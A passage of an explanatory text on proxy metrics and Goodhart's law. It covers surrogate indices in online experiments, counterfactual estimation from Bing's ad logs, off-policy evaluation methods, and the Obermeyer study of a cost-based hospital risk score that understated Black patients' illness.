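Google's extra ads would violate this condition if S were clicks in the first two weeks. If one user clicks ten ads while seeing the normal number and another clicks ten while seeing more, their surrogates are equal. But the second user will keep seeing more ads and will probably keep learning to ignore them. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this problem affects any permanent change, because the change keeps affecting users after the test has ended.

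A strong correlation between S and Y across users does not establish the condition. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and are often still using it a year later. A change that gets people to watch for longer this week, such as starting the next video automatically, doesn't give them more free time, so its effect on this week's viewing may be a poor predictor of its effect on next year's. Researchers used several methods to estimate the long-run effects of ads from ordinary records, and compared the estimates with the results of Pandora's experiment. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even though some methods controlled for many differences between users.

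The surrogate index, a method by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, combines several short-term metrics into one prediction. Analysts take past users whose long-term outcomes are known and fit a function

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which gives the average outcome for users with short-term metrics s and characteristics x, such as age or country. They then calculate h for every user in a new experiment. The difference between the average h in the two groups is the predicted long-term effect.

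The prediction is correct if the surrogacy condition holds given x, if no hidden factor such as free time influences both S and Y, and if the relationship in the old data still holds for the new users. Users' predicted outcomes vary less than their real ones, so the confidence interval is often much narrower than one from a long experiment. The interval doesn't account for the chance that an assumption is false, so the prediction can be badly wrong even when the interval is narrow.

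### Netflix's test on 200 experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked such predictions at Netflix for 1,098 versions tested in 200 experiments. They predicted the effect on day 63 from the first 14 days of data on the same metric, then compared the predictions with the effects Netflix later measured. The statistical conclusions agreed in about 95% of cases.

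That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes have no detectable effect and are easy to classify correctly. The surrogate index found 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026), a paper on checking proxies, puts the index's precision, the share of its recommended launches that the later results supported, at 79%. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 versions had a significant benefit on day 63 and none did significant harm. At these rates, the index would find 65 of the good versions, miss the other 35 and wrongly recommend about 17 others, making about 52 mistakes in total. It would agree with the day-63 results in 95% of cases, compared with 90% for a rule that never launched anything.

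The test still supports using early results for ordinary decisions at Netflix, and Sigerson and colleagues report that elaborate surrogates often do little better than the early value of the long-term metric. However, day 63 may be too early for some changes. In the invented ads example, revenue is still up 0.5% on day 63, so even a surrogate that predicted this effect perfectly would favour the extra ads.

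### Fitting proxies to past experiments

A company with many past experiments can ask directly which short-term effects went together with long-term effects. Random assignment avoids much of the problem of free time. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system at Google. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term metric:

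quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / effect variance).

Here r is the correlation between the two true effects. The noise variance measures how much the measured effect on the proxy varies by chance, and the effect variance measures how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments. The noise variance shrinks as the number of users grows, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

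In an invented example, return visits have r = 0.9 and a noise variance eight times the effect variance, so their quality is 0.9/3 = 0.30. Clicks have r = 0.5 and a noise variance only 0.56 times the effect variance. Their quality is 0.40, which makes them the better proxy. With 16 times as many users, both ratios fall to a sixteenth. The quality of return visits rises to 0.73 and that of clicks to 0.49, so return visits become the better proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies, using the same mathematics that investors use to choose a mix of shares. Two proxies that nearly always move together do not both get a large weight.

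Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found the same conflict in 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The metrics that reacted most often to changes tended to agree least with the long-term metric. The early value of the long-term metric agreed best but was the least sensitive. The researchers searched for combinations of metrics in which neither sensitivity nor agreement could improve without a loss in the other. The resulting proxies were eight times as sensitive as the long-term metric and consistently moved in the same direction as it. But the long-term value was an average over the last seven days of each experiment, so the results don't cover effects that appear after an experiment ends.

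Netflix has also adopted a proxy of this kind. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company compared the proxy with its previous decision metric on 123 past tests, and has since calculated it for 257 tests.

Chance can make a proxy look better than it is. If the new version gets slightly more of the enthusiastic users, both clicks and later visits will be higher in that group even if the change does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that analysts can see this by randomly reassigning users to create fake experiments. These have no true effects, but their measured effects on clicks and visits can still be strongly related. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves and compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the long-term metric in the other, because the halves share the true effect but not the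 chance differences in who got the new version.

All these methods depend on the next experiment resembling the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues treat the effects in every experiment as random draws from the same distribution, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A workshop participant gave an example of how it can fail. In past experiments, use on day 7 may have predicted use on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, use on day 7 will rise for a reason absent from the earlier data, so it may no longer predict use on day 60.

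### PROXIMA and misleading segments

A proxy can work on average and mislead for some users. Amudala gives the example of longer watch time, which may be a good sign for new users but indicate tiredness in heavy users who later leave. His tool, PROXIMA, uses past experiments to score a proxy from 0 to 1:

R = 0.6C + 0.2D + 0.2(1 − F).

C is the correlation between the effect on the proxy and the effect on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the effect on the proxy has the opposite sign to the long-term effect on all users.

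Amudala tested PROXIMA on public data from the advertising company Criteo and on KuaiRec, a public dataset from a short-video app. The best proxies scored 0.80 on Criteo and 0.62 on KuaiRec, with fragility rates of 13% and 68%. Decisions based on these proxies matched those based on the long-term outcome in 98.4% of cases on average, but this is weak evidence that PROXIMA works.

The 50 Criteo experiments are random slices of a single advertising trial, and the long-term outcome favoured launching in all of them. It also favoured launching in 29 of the 30 simulated KuaiRec experiments. Launching every change without looking at any data would therefore have matched the headline result. The best-scoring proxies led to a launch decision in every experiment. Choosing the proxy with the highest correlation led to the same decisions, so the rest of the score did not improve them.

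We also learn little about correlation from the slices. They all come from the same trial, so the true effect should be practically the same in each, and the measured effects differ mainly by chance. The correlation of 0.42 that Amudala found on Criteo between effects on visits and effects on purchases may therefore show only that slices with more eager visitors also had more buyers.

Amudala shows that PROXIMA gives a low score to a bad proxy, a metric labelled as the rate at which video playback stalls. This metric moved in the opposite direction to the outcome in all 50 experiments on Criteo. With its sign reversed, it would have matched the outcome's direction every time, so the test shows only that PROXIMA can detect a metric that moves the wrong way.

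The check on segments has a more serious flaw, because it compares the effect on the proxy in each segment with the effect on the outcome across all users. Suppose watch time rises among both new and heavy users, the heavy users later leave, and retention still rises overall. PROXIMA flags nothing, although this is the failure that Amudala set out to find. If heavy users instead watch less and then leave, PROXIMA calls the segment fragile, even though the drop in watch time correctly predicted their departure. Amudala chose this comparison because a company usually makes one launch decision for everyone, but analysts would have to compare the proxy with the outcome in the same segment to find where it misleads.

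He acknowledges that the experiments were simulated and that the tool does not correct for sign changes that happen by chance. Checking proxies by segment is sensible, but it needs testing on many real experiments, including some that did long-term harm.

### When teams design for the surrogate

Likes help predict whether Spotify's users will stay, but that relationship would not hold if the like button were made larger. As an invented example, suppose half of all users are casual listeners who like 2 songs a month, and 60% of them still use the service after a year. The other half are keen listeners who like 10 songs a month, and 90% of them stay. Across users, each extra monthly like is associated with a retention rate 3.75 percentage points higher.

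A larger button raises everyone's likes by 20%, from an average of 6 to 7.2. A model fitted to the old data predicts that retention will rise by 4.5 points. But a keen listener who used to like 10 songs and now likes 12 is no more likely to stay. The surrogacy condition fails because the same number of likes now indicates a less keen listener than before.

If a team improves the recommendations instead, people find more songs they enjoy, and both likes and retention may rise. Past experiments of this kind would make likes look like an excellent surrogate for retention. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk abstract, argues that the correlation matters less than whether gains in the surrogate keep producing matching gains in the target as optimisation proceeds.

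Even if likes help to cause retention, they could still be a poor thing to maximise. Schultzberg suggests that the benefit may disappear once a user has liked hundreds of songs, and could even become a harm if people come back to a library full of songs they do not much care for. A team that tracks predictions of a customer's lifetime value may miss the problem, because it can see the prediction rise without knowing that likes account for the whole increase. He recommends showing each part of the prediction separately and being suspicious if only one has improved.

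The dissimilar proxies he recommends could include the number of days people listen and the variety of music they play. Better recommendations could raise both. The number of shares would be a less useful addition if the team had also made the share button larger.

Spotify, for example, can use its 10% holdout to compare retention six weeks after a launch. With a million users and retention of about 80%, the 95% interval around the difference would be roughly ±0.26 percentage points. If most of the predicted 4.5-point gain should have appeared by then, its absence would be easy to detect. Slower effects require a longer holdout. In the invented ads example, revenue is still up 1.7% after six weeks, and the holdout would have to run for more than ten weeks to show a loss.

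## Bing's ad placement: estimating other policies from logs

Holdouts and A/B tests cover only the versions that a company runs. Bing's advertising system had far more possible settings than its engineers could try, since each experiment typically took a couple of months. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used data that Bing had already collected to estimate what the system would have shown and earned under other settings.

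When someone searches on Bing, advertisers compete in an automatic auction. A model predicts the probability of a click on each ad, and the system multiplies this probability by the advertiser's bid to get a score. An ad needs a score above a minimum, called the reserve, to appear in the mainline, the prominent position above the search results. Ads that fall short can still appear in the less noticeable sidebar. Raising the reserve therefore reduces the number of ads in the mainline.

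### Why logged outcomes mislead

An engineer might want to know whether a strong ad at the top of the page helps or hurts the ad below it. Bottou and colleagues took two groups of 2,000 pages from three hours of Bing's traffic. The click model had estimated the top ad's chance of a click at less than 15% in one group and at least 15% in the other. The table gives the share of pages on which users clicked the second ad.

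| Prediction for the top ad | All pages | Low prediction for the second ad | High prediction for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, people clicked the second ad more often when it was below a strong top ad, but among pages with similar predictions for the second ad, they clicked it less often. The difference is probably due to what people were searching for. Someone who wants to buy car insurance is more likely to click any ad, so strong top ads and clicks on second ads tend to occur on the same pages. An engineer who took the first column as cause and effect might place more ads below strong ones and gain nothing.

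Splitting the pages does not settle the question either, because another hidden cause could reverse the result again. The groups are also small, and no difference between the two rows is statistically significant by the usual test.

Suppose the second comparison is right, and the engineers give the click model this extra information. Its predictions become more accurate, and it predicts fewer clicks for second ads on commercial searches, so more of those ads miss the reserve and move to the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expect that Bing would probably lose clicks and money despite the more accurate model. Prediction accuracy is a proxy, and the logs contain no direct evidence of what the change would do to revenue.

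### Randomising the live system

Engineers can test some systems on old data. For example, they can compare two image classifiers by running both on the same labelled images and counting the mistakes, because the correct label does not depend on the classifier's answer. This method does not work for ad placement, because clicks depend on which ads appear, and nobody knows exactly how.

Bottou and colleagues therefore added randomness to the live system. For each page in one slice of traffic, Bing multiplied the mainline reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 about 95% of the time. The number was unrelated to the user's intention, so any relationship between it and the clicks had to come from the reserves or from chance. The researchers collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

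To estimate the effect of lowering all reserves by 18%, they gave more weight to pages whose random multiplier would have been more common under the lower reserves. By their formula, a page with a multiplier of 0.8 gets a weight of about 1.19, and a page with 1.5 gets about 0.30. The weighted averages of ads, clicks and revenue per page estimate what Bing would have recorded with those reserves.

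Bing also ran a second group of equal size with reserves actually lowered by about 18%. All three measured metrics closely matched the estimates. Compared with ordinary traffic, the randomisation itself slightly increased the number of mainline ads but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

The same 22 million pages could be used to estimate the effects of other policies, such as raising the reserves more for some searches than for others. Users see the ads on a page but not the scores behind them, and many different reserves produce the same page. For clicks, the weight can therefore compare how likely each policy was to produce those ads, rather than how likely it was to draw one exact multiplier. This made the estimates accurate over a considerably wider range of reserves.

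### One log, many metrics

The method works for any system that chooses partly at random and records the probabilities. Let x be the situation, a the choice, and y_k the logged value of metric k. Here π0 is the live policy that produced the log and π is the alternative. The average of metric k under π is

V_k(π) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π(a|x) E[y_k | x, a],

where P(x) is how often situation x occurs. Multiplying and dividing each term by π0(a|x) gives

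V_k(π) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] · E[y_k | x, a].

This is now an average over the situations and choices that the live policy produces, and the log is a sample of those. With n logged choices,

V_k(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] · y_k.

The ratio in brackets is the weight w. Statisticians call π0(a|x) the propensity and the method inverse propensity scoring. The weight does not depend on k, so an analyst can calculate it once and use it to estimate every metric in the log for a policy that nobody has run.

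In an invented example, a service has logged 1,000 impressions, with a record for each of whether the viewer clicked and whether they were satisfied. The live policy picks one of two items at random, and the alternative policy swaps how often each is shown.

| Item | Live share | Alternative share | Weight | Clicked | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 4 | 6% | 60% |

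Under the live policy, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 6% = 9.2% of impressions lead to a click, and 36% satisfy the viewer. After weighting, the 800 impressions of A count as 200 and the 200 impressions of B count as 800. The estimated click rate falls to 6.8%, and the estimated satisfaction rate rises to 54%.

A system trained on clicks would learn to prefer A, and its click rate would rise as it did. Using the weighted log, the operator can estimate that the live policy's click rate is 2.4 percentage points higher than the alternative's and its satisfaction rate is 18 points lower. This is the pattern of a rising proxy and a falling target measure. The operator can also estimate that always showing A, which is where further training on clicks would lead, would get 10% clicks and 30% satisfaction.

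The estimates are less precise than 1,000 impressions would suggest, because 200 of them carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 3,250 ≈ 308,

so the weighted log is about as informative as 308 impressions collected under the alternative itself. The 95% interval for the change in satisfaction is 18 ± 6.7 points, which is clearly a gain. The interval for clicks, −2.4 ± 2.4 points, just reaches zero.

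Logs can also reveal a bad proxy before anyone optimises it much. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, studied marketing messages at Thumbtack, an online marketplace where the outcome that matters comes weeks after the message. They built artificial data in which a fast proxy correlated strongly with the later outcome across users (0.77) but ranked the messages in exactly the wrong order. Choosing the message with the highest proxy gave a result 50% worse than picking at random. Comparing the average proxy and average outcome for each message exposed the problem. In Thumbtack's real data, the two rankings were also negatively correlated (−0.80), but with only five messages the interval was too wide for a firm conclusion. Lee and colleagues advise dropping a proxy when this correlation is clearly negative and running a live test otherwise.

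### What each correction costs

A few very large weights can dominate an estimate. The table compares several ways to reduce this problem, using the satisfaction estimate from the invented example, where the correct answer is 54%.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 54% | ±7.9 points | High variance |
| Self-normalised | 54% | ±5.5 points | Small bias, which shrinks as the log grows |
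| Weights capped at 2 | 30% | ±3.9 points | Large bias |
| Capped and self-normalised | 50% | ±4.8 points | Moderate bias |
| Doubly robust, with a poor model | 54% | ±5.6 points | Needs a model of the outcome |

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. If by chance the log contains 230 impressions of B instead of 200, the weights add up to about 1,113, and the plain estimate of satisfaction rises to 61%. Dividing by 1,113 brings it back to 55%.

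Clipping limits the largest weights. In this example, a cap of 2 narrows the interval but puts the estimate below the live policy's 36%, so the operator would reject the better policy. Bottou and colleagues use a stricter version that gives zero weight to any choice above a limit, then calculate how much this could have removed from the estimate. If the limit excluded B, the estimate would be 6% and the average weight only 0.2. Between none and all of the missing 80% of users could have been satisfied, so overall satisfaction would lie between 6% and 86%, before sampling error. At Bing, they set the limit at the fifth largest weight, so they lost almost nothing.

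They report the two kinds of uncertainty separately because the remedies differ. Collecting more of the same data is enough to reduce a large sampling error, but narrowing a wide gap left by clipping requires more randomness in the live system.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model q̂_k(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each choice:

V_k(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ Σ_a π(a|x) q̂_k(x, a) + w (y_k − q̂_k(x, a_logged)) ].

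The first part is the model's prediction for the alternative policy, and the second corrects it with the weighted errors on logged choices. Suppose the model correctly predicts that A satisfies 30% of viewers but predicts 50% for B when the true figure is 60%. It then predicts 46% for the alternative policy. The correction for B adds 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 8 points, which gives 54%. The estimator is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be far from the true value. Large weights still add noise wherever the model predicts poorly.

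The differences can be much larger. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on simulated ad auctions, where the true improvements in click rate were between about 35% and 42%. The typical error was 356 percentage points with plain weights, 20 with self-normalisation and 5 with self-normalised weights capped at the 99th percentile.

### Where the log has no answer

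Reweighting requires overlap, meaning the live policy must sometimes make every choice that the alternative would make. Suppose an alternative policy gives half its impressions to a new item C, 40% to A and 10% to B, but the live policy never showed C. Every logged impression then gets a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000, even though the logs have no data on half of the alternative policy's impressions. The self-normalised estimate of satisfaction is 36%, the same as for the live policy, because this method amounts to assuming that C is like the average of A and B. Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalisation for this reason. The missing data can be detected from the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

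Many live systems do not randomise. In most ad auctions, the ad with the highest score always wins, so every losing ad has zero probability of being shown. Yeom and colleagues show that plain weighting then gives a weight of 1 to pages on which the new policy would have chosen the same ad, and a weight of zero to all others. The new policy can therefore never appear better than the old one, however good it is.

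Some methods work around this by replacing known probabilities with estimates. At NAVER, a South Korean internet company, Yeom and colleagues model the usual level of competing scores to approximate an ad's chance of winning. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem at Meta, where several later steps can change which ad appears and nobody logs the probabilities. They train a classifier to estimate which policy chose a given ad for a given user. If the classifier rates a candidate policy as three times as likely as the live one, the impression gets a weight of 3. Neither method can supply outcomes for ads that the live system never showed to comparable users. Malmir and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their model-based estimates, and the part of the bound due to this missing overlap does not shrink as the log grows.

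Estimates also lose precision quickly as reserves approach the edge of the range the live system used. In theory, Bing's 22 million pages give an effective sample size of about 14 million for estimating the effect of an 18% cut in reserves, about 106,000 for doubled reserves, and about 33 for tripled reserves.

When someone searches the log for the best policy, the highest estimate may well belong to a policy that the live system barely explored, where a few lucky clicks carry very large weights. The estimate is then a proxy that fails when someone optimises it. Bottou and colleagues avoid this by choosing the policy with the highest clipped estimate, which counts unexplored choices as zero.

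Long sequences make the problem worse. If satisfaction depends on everything a viewer saw in a session, the weight for that session is the product of the weights for each choice. In the invented example, each additional choice divides the effective sample size by 3.25. A million sessions therefore have an effective sample size of about 308,000 with one choice each, 2,800 with five and eight with ten. The estimate is also for a fixed policy, and as Lee and colleagues point out, it cannot be used to predict how a system that keeps learning will change once it is live.

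Weighting cannot recover outcomes that were never recorded. In the example, every viewer answered the questionnaire, but at Kuaishou's response rate a service would need more than ten million views to collect 1,000 answers. The weights also do not correct for who answers, so an item whose unhappy viewers skip the questionnaire looks better than it is, whichever policy is being estimated.

### When users and advertisers react

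The estimates for Bing assume that what happens on one page does not affect any other. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption, and ask what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Bing assigned page views, not users, to the groups, so the same person could see pages from several groups. The close match with the live test is good evidence for the weighting, but the test could not have detected users slowly learning to ignore ads, as Google's users did, or advertisers changing their bids.

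Because of this assumption, Bottou and colleagues recommend measuring proxies for user and advertiser satisfaction as well as revenue, such as relevance ratings from human judges and an estimate of how much more clicks are worth to advertisers than they cost. They applied this when they tuned auction settings using 12 million randomised pages, maximising the ads' estimated value to advertisers instead of Bing's revenue and limiting the average number of mainline ads so that users would not see too many.

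Ordinary A/B tests also miss part of the advertisers' reaction, because the same advertisers bid in both groups. If they lower their bids because of the new version, revenue also falls in the old version's group. Advertisers are hard to divide into groups because each auction involves several of them. Bottou and colleagues think controlling for users and advertisers at the same time is probably impossible.

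Some analysts rerun old auctions with new reserve prices and accept this limit. In *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026), an ad that sold for $0.60 after a top bid of $1.00 would bring in $0.80 under a reserve of $0.80, and nothing under a reserve of $1.10 (the prices are invented). Because the calculation keeps every bid the same, the paper uses the results to screen policies, sorting them into certified, dominated and unresolved.

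Bottou and colleagues go further and propose a way to estimate how advertisers would react to a small change. It assumes that each advertiser a chooses the bid b_a that maximises V_a Y_a − Z_a, where V_a is the value of a click, Y_a the expected number of clicks and Z_a their expected cost. At the best bid, a slightly higher one would add as much cost as value, so

V_a = (∂Z_a/∂b_a) / (∂Y_a/∂b_a).

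(The paper prints this ratio upside down, which does not fit its own condition for the best bid.) For example, if raising a bid by one cent brings ten more clicks and costs $5 more, a click must be worth about $0.50 to that advertiser.

To estimate the two slopes, Bing would need to vary the bids at random, but it cannot charge advertisers based on bids they did not make. Multiplying the predicted click rate by a random number has exactly the same effect on the ranking, so Bing can do that instead and still base prices on the real bids.

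Once the click values are known, the researchers calculate how each bid would move after a small change in a setting θ. The total effect on a metric Y is

dY/dθ = ∂Y/∂θ + Σ_a (∂Y/∂b_a)(db_a/dθ).

The first term is the effect with fixed bids, and ordinary reweighting measures only this term. As an invented example, a 1% rise in reserves might increase revenue by 0.5% with fixed bids, while lower bids reduce it by 0.7%. The change would reduce revenue overall even though the log-based estimate was positive.

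The method covers only small changes and advertisers whose ads appear often enough to provide data. It leaves out potential new advertisers, and it can fail when an advertiser has no profitable bid. Bottou and colleagues say that the same approach could include users if experiments measured how they respond to ad quality, but acknowledge that nobody had yet carried out the full programme.

### How well the estimates match live tests

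At Meta, Malmir and colleagues compared estimates for six ad-ranking policies with the click rates each achieved in a live A/B test. The doubly robust estimates were off by about 2% on average, and plain weighting by 4%. Models that predicted clicks without a weighted correction were off by 12% to 14%. The two weighted methods did well, considering that the weights themselves were estimates.

Picking the best of the five candidates was much harder. The most successful method chose correctly in 44% of cases and plain weighting in 24%, compared with 20% for a random guess. The candidates were nearly tied. By one method's estimates, the top candidate was ahead by just 0.15% on average, and the top two swapped places in 24 of 50 random subsamples. An average error of 2% is small enough to detect a policy that loses a tenth of its clicks, but far too large to separate two policies this close.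 All 50 subsamples come from one test, so they provide little evidence about how the methods would perform on other policies.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared self-normalised estimates from randomised logs with the results of 11 A/B tests at Netflix. The tests removed some of the rows of titles that make up the homepage to measure how much engagement each contributed. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects. This is strong evidence that the logs can rank rows by their contribution, but it does not establish that the estimated sizes are right, because estimates that were all double the true size would explain just as much of the variation.

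Netflix also uses such estimates to monitor its recommenders. The estimates measure how much engagement the system would lose if it had to replace a title with its next best choice, which separates the title's appeal from how prominently the system displays it. The estimate for one title once dropped suddenly while those for similar titles stayed stable. This comparison helped engineers find that the model had been learning from data that misattributed some of the title's positive outcomes.

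NAVER's evidence comes from a single two-week A/B test of two click models. Yeom and colleagues report that their estimates had the right direction on 13 of 14 days (92.9%), compared with 11 days for a simpler method. The typical error was about the same size for both methods. In their simulation the direction was right every time, but all six alternatives were better than the logging policy, so always predicting an improvement would have done equally well.

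Estimates from logs can even beat a live test at choosing between two similar policies. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, ran 10,000 simulated trials in which policy B was truly better than policy A. Comparing the averages of two A/B groups picked the wrong policy in 27% of trials. Reweighting a log from policy A alone did so in only 9%. The reason lies in the variance of a difference:

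Var(V̂_A − V̂_B) = Var(V̂_A) + Var(V̂_B) − 2 Cov(V̂_A, V̂_B).

The two groups of an A/B test contain different people, so the last term is zero. When both estimates come from the same log, an unusually eager set of users raises both, and the error largely cancels in the difference between them. Each estimate is noisier, though, than the average from an A/B group. Konishi and colleagues use the same idea to improve A/B tests, and report that their method needs half the data for the same error rate. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also combines the two methods, but still calls live tests the gold standard for comparing systems.

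NAVER now screens new models with its estimates before any live test, and has blocked one model because its score was low. This saves money and protects users from bad models. But NAVER cannot find out if the estimate for a blocked model was wrong, and its record of successful predictions will contain only models that passed the screen. Running a small live test on a random sample of the rejected models would show how often the screen rejects models that would have done well.

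## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems offer some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These care management programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict what patients would cost, but health systems used it to find those with the greatest health needs.

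### Why cost seemed a reasonable proxy

A programme does the most good if its places go to the patients who will benefit most, but nobody can observe benefit in advance. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes how developers replace benefit with cost in two steps. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and then use cost to measure need.

Cost is a sensible choice in several ways. Sicker patients generally receive more care, and insurers already record what it costs. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises someone's needs efficiently and that the data need no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The programmes are also partly meant to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*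 (2020) points out that for some developers cost is the actual target, not a proxy. But this algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs.

Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to travel to an appointment or take time off work. Patients' relationships with their doctors probably matter too. In a trial cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

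Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A model that predicts every patient's cost perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Improving the model's accuracy cannot remove this gap, because its predictions are already correct. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the real algorithm did, does not remove it either, because the costs themselves differ. In the simple model of Goodhart's law, the proxy's error was random noise, but here the proxy understates illness on average for one group, so choosing patients by cost gives that group fewer places than choosing by illness would.

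### Checking one score against several outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims. The researchers linked the scores to the costs and medical records of the following year, and then compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If R is the score and Y_k is outcome k, the score treats the two groups alike on that outcome when

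E[Y_k | R, Black] = E[Y_k | R, White].

This is a form of calibration, and a score can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for another.

| Outcome | Position in the ranking | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

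The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients.

The number of conditions depends on what doctors diagnose and record, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their long-term blood sugar differed by 0.6 percentage points, a gap associated with a difference of about 30% in mortality in earlier studies. The way doctors record diagnoses could not easily explain all these results.

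Someone who checked the score only against cost would have found it about equally accurate for both groups. If anything, it slightly underestimated the costs of Black patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review, suggests that developers might have found the problem earlier with a metric that does not depend on predictive performance. One such metric, statistical parity, requires a score to select the same share of each group, but it would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so by this metric the score favoured them. Developers could see that it selected too few Black patients for how ill they were only by including illness among the outcomes.

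### Enrolment under a different label

To measure how the health gap affected the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a ranking without it. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

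This figure measures the size of the gap. A corrected score would probably not reach it, because the swaps use the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a score is calculated, and they only move places from White patients to Black patients.

The researchers therefore trained three new scores, which differed only in the label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. They trained each score on two thirds of the data, without using race, and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

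| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with patients selected by the score trained on conditions, those selected by the score trained on total cost account for 4.4 percentage points more of the costs and 4.3 points less of the illness. The proxy again rises while the target measure falls. Both groups account for almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a health system that wants to prevent expensive emergencies would lose very little by predicting illness instead of total cost.

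These comparisons did not need the importance weighting that Bing used, because the hospital's records show how ill each patient was whether or not they got a place in the programme. They are valid only if the programme had little effect on the measured outcomes. If it had quickly made high-scoring patients healthier, the score would seem to have chosen people who were not very ill. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

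Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random selection with the same enrolment rate at each score would have made this share 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83 in their test). If the same number of places had gone to the patients with the highest predicted costs, 17.2% of the group would have been Black, and the group would have accounted for 4.7% of all chronic conditions. Selecting the patients with the most predicted conditions would have raised these figures to 29.2% and 7.6%.

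### The manufacturer's revised label

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after completing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the study on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, so the problem extended beyond one hospital.

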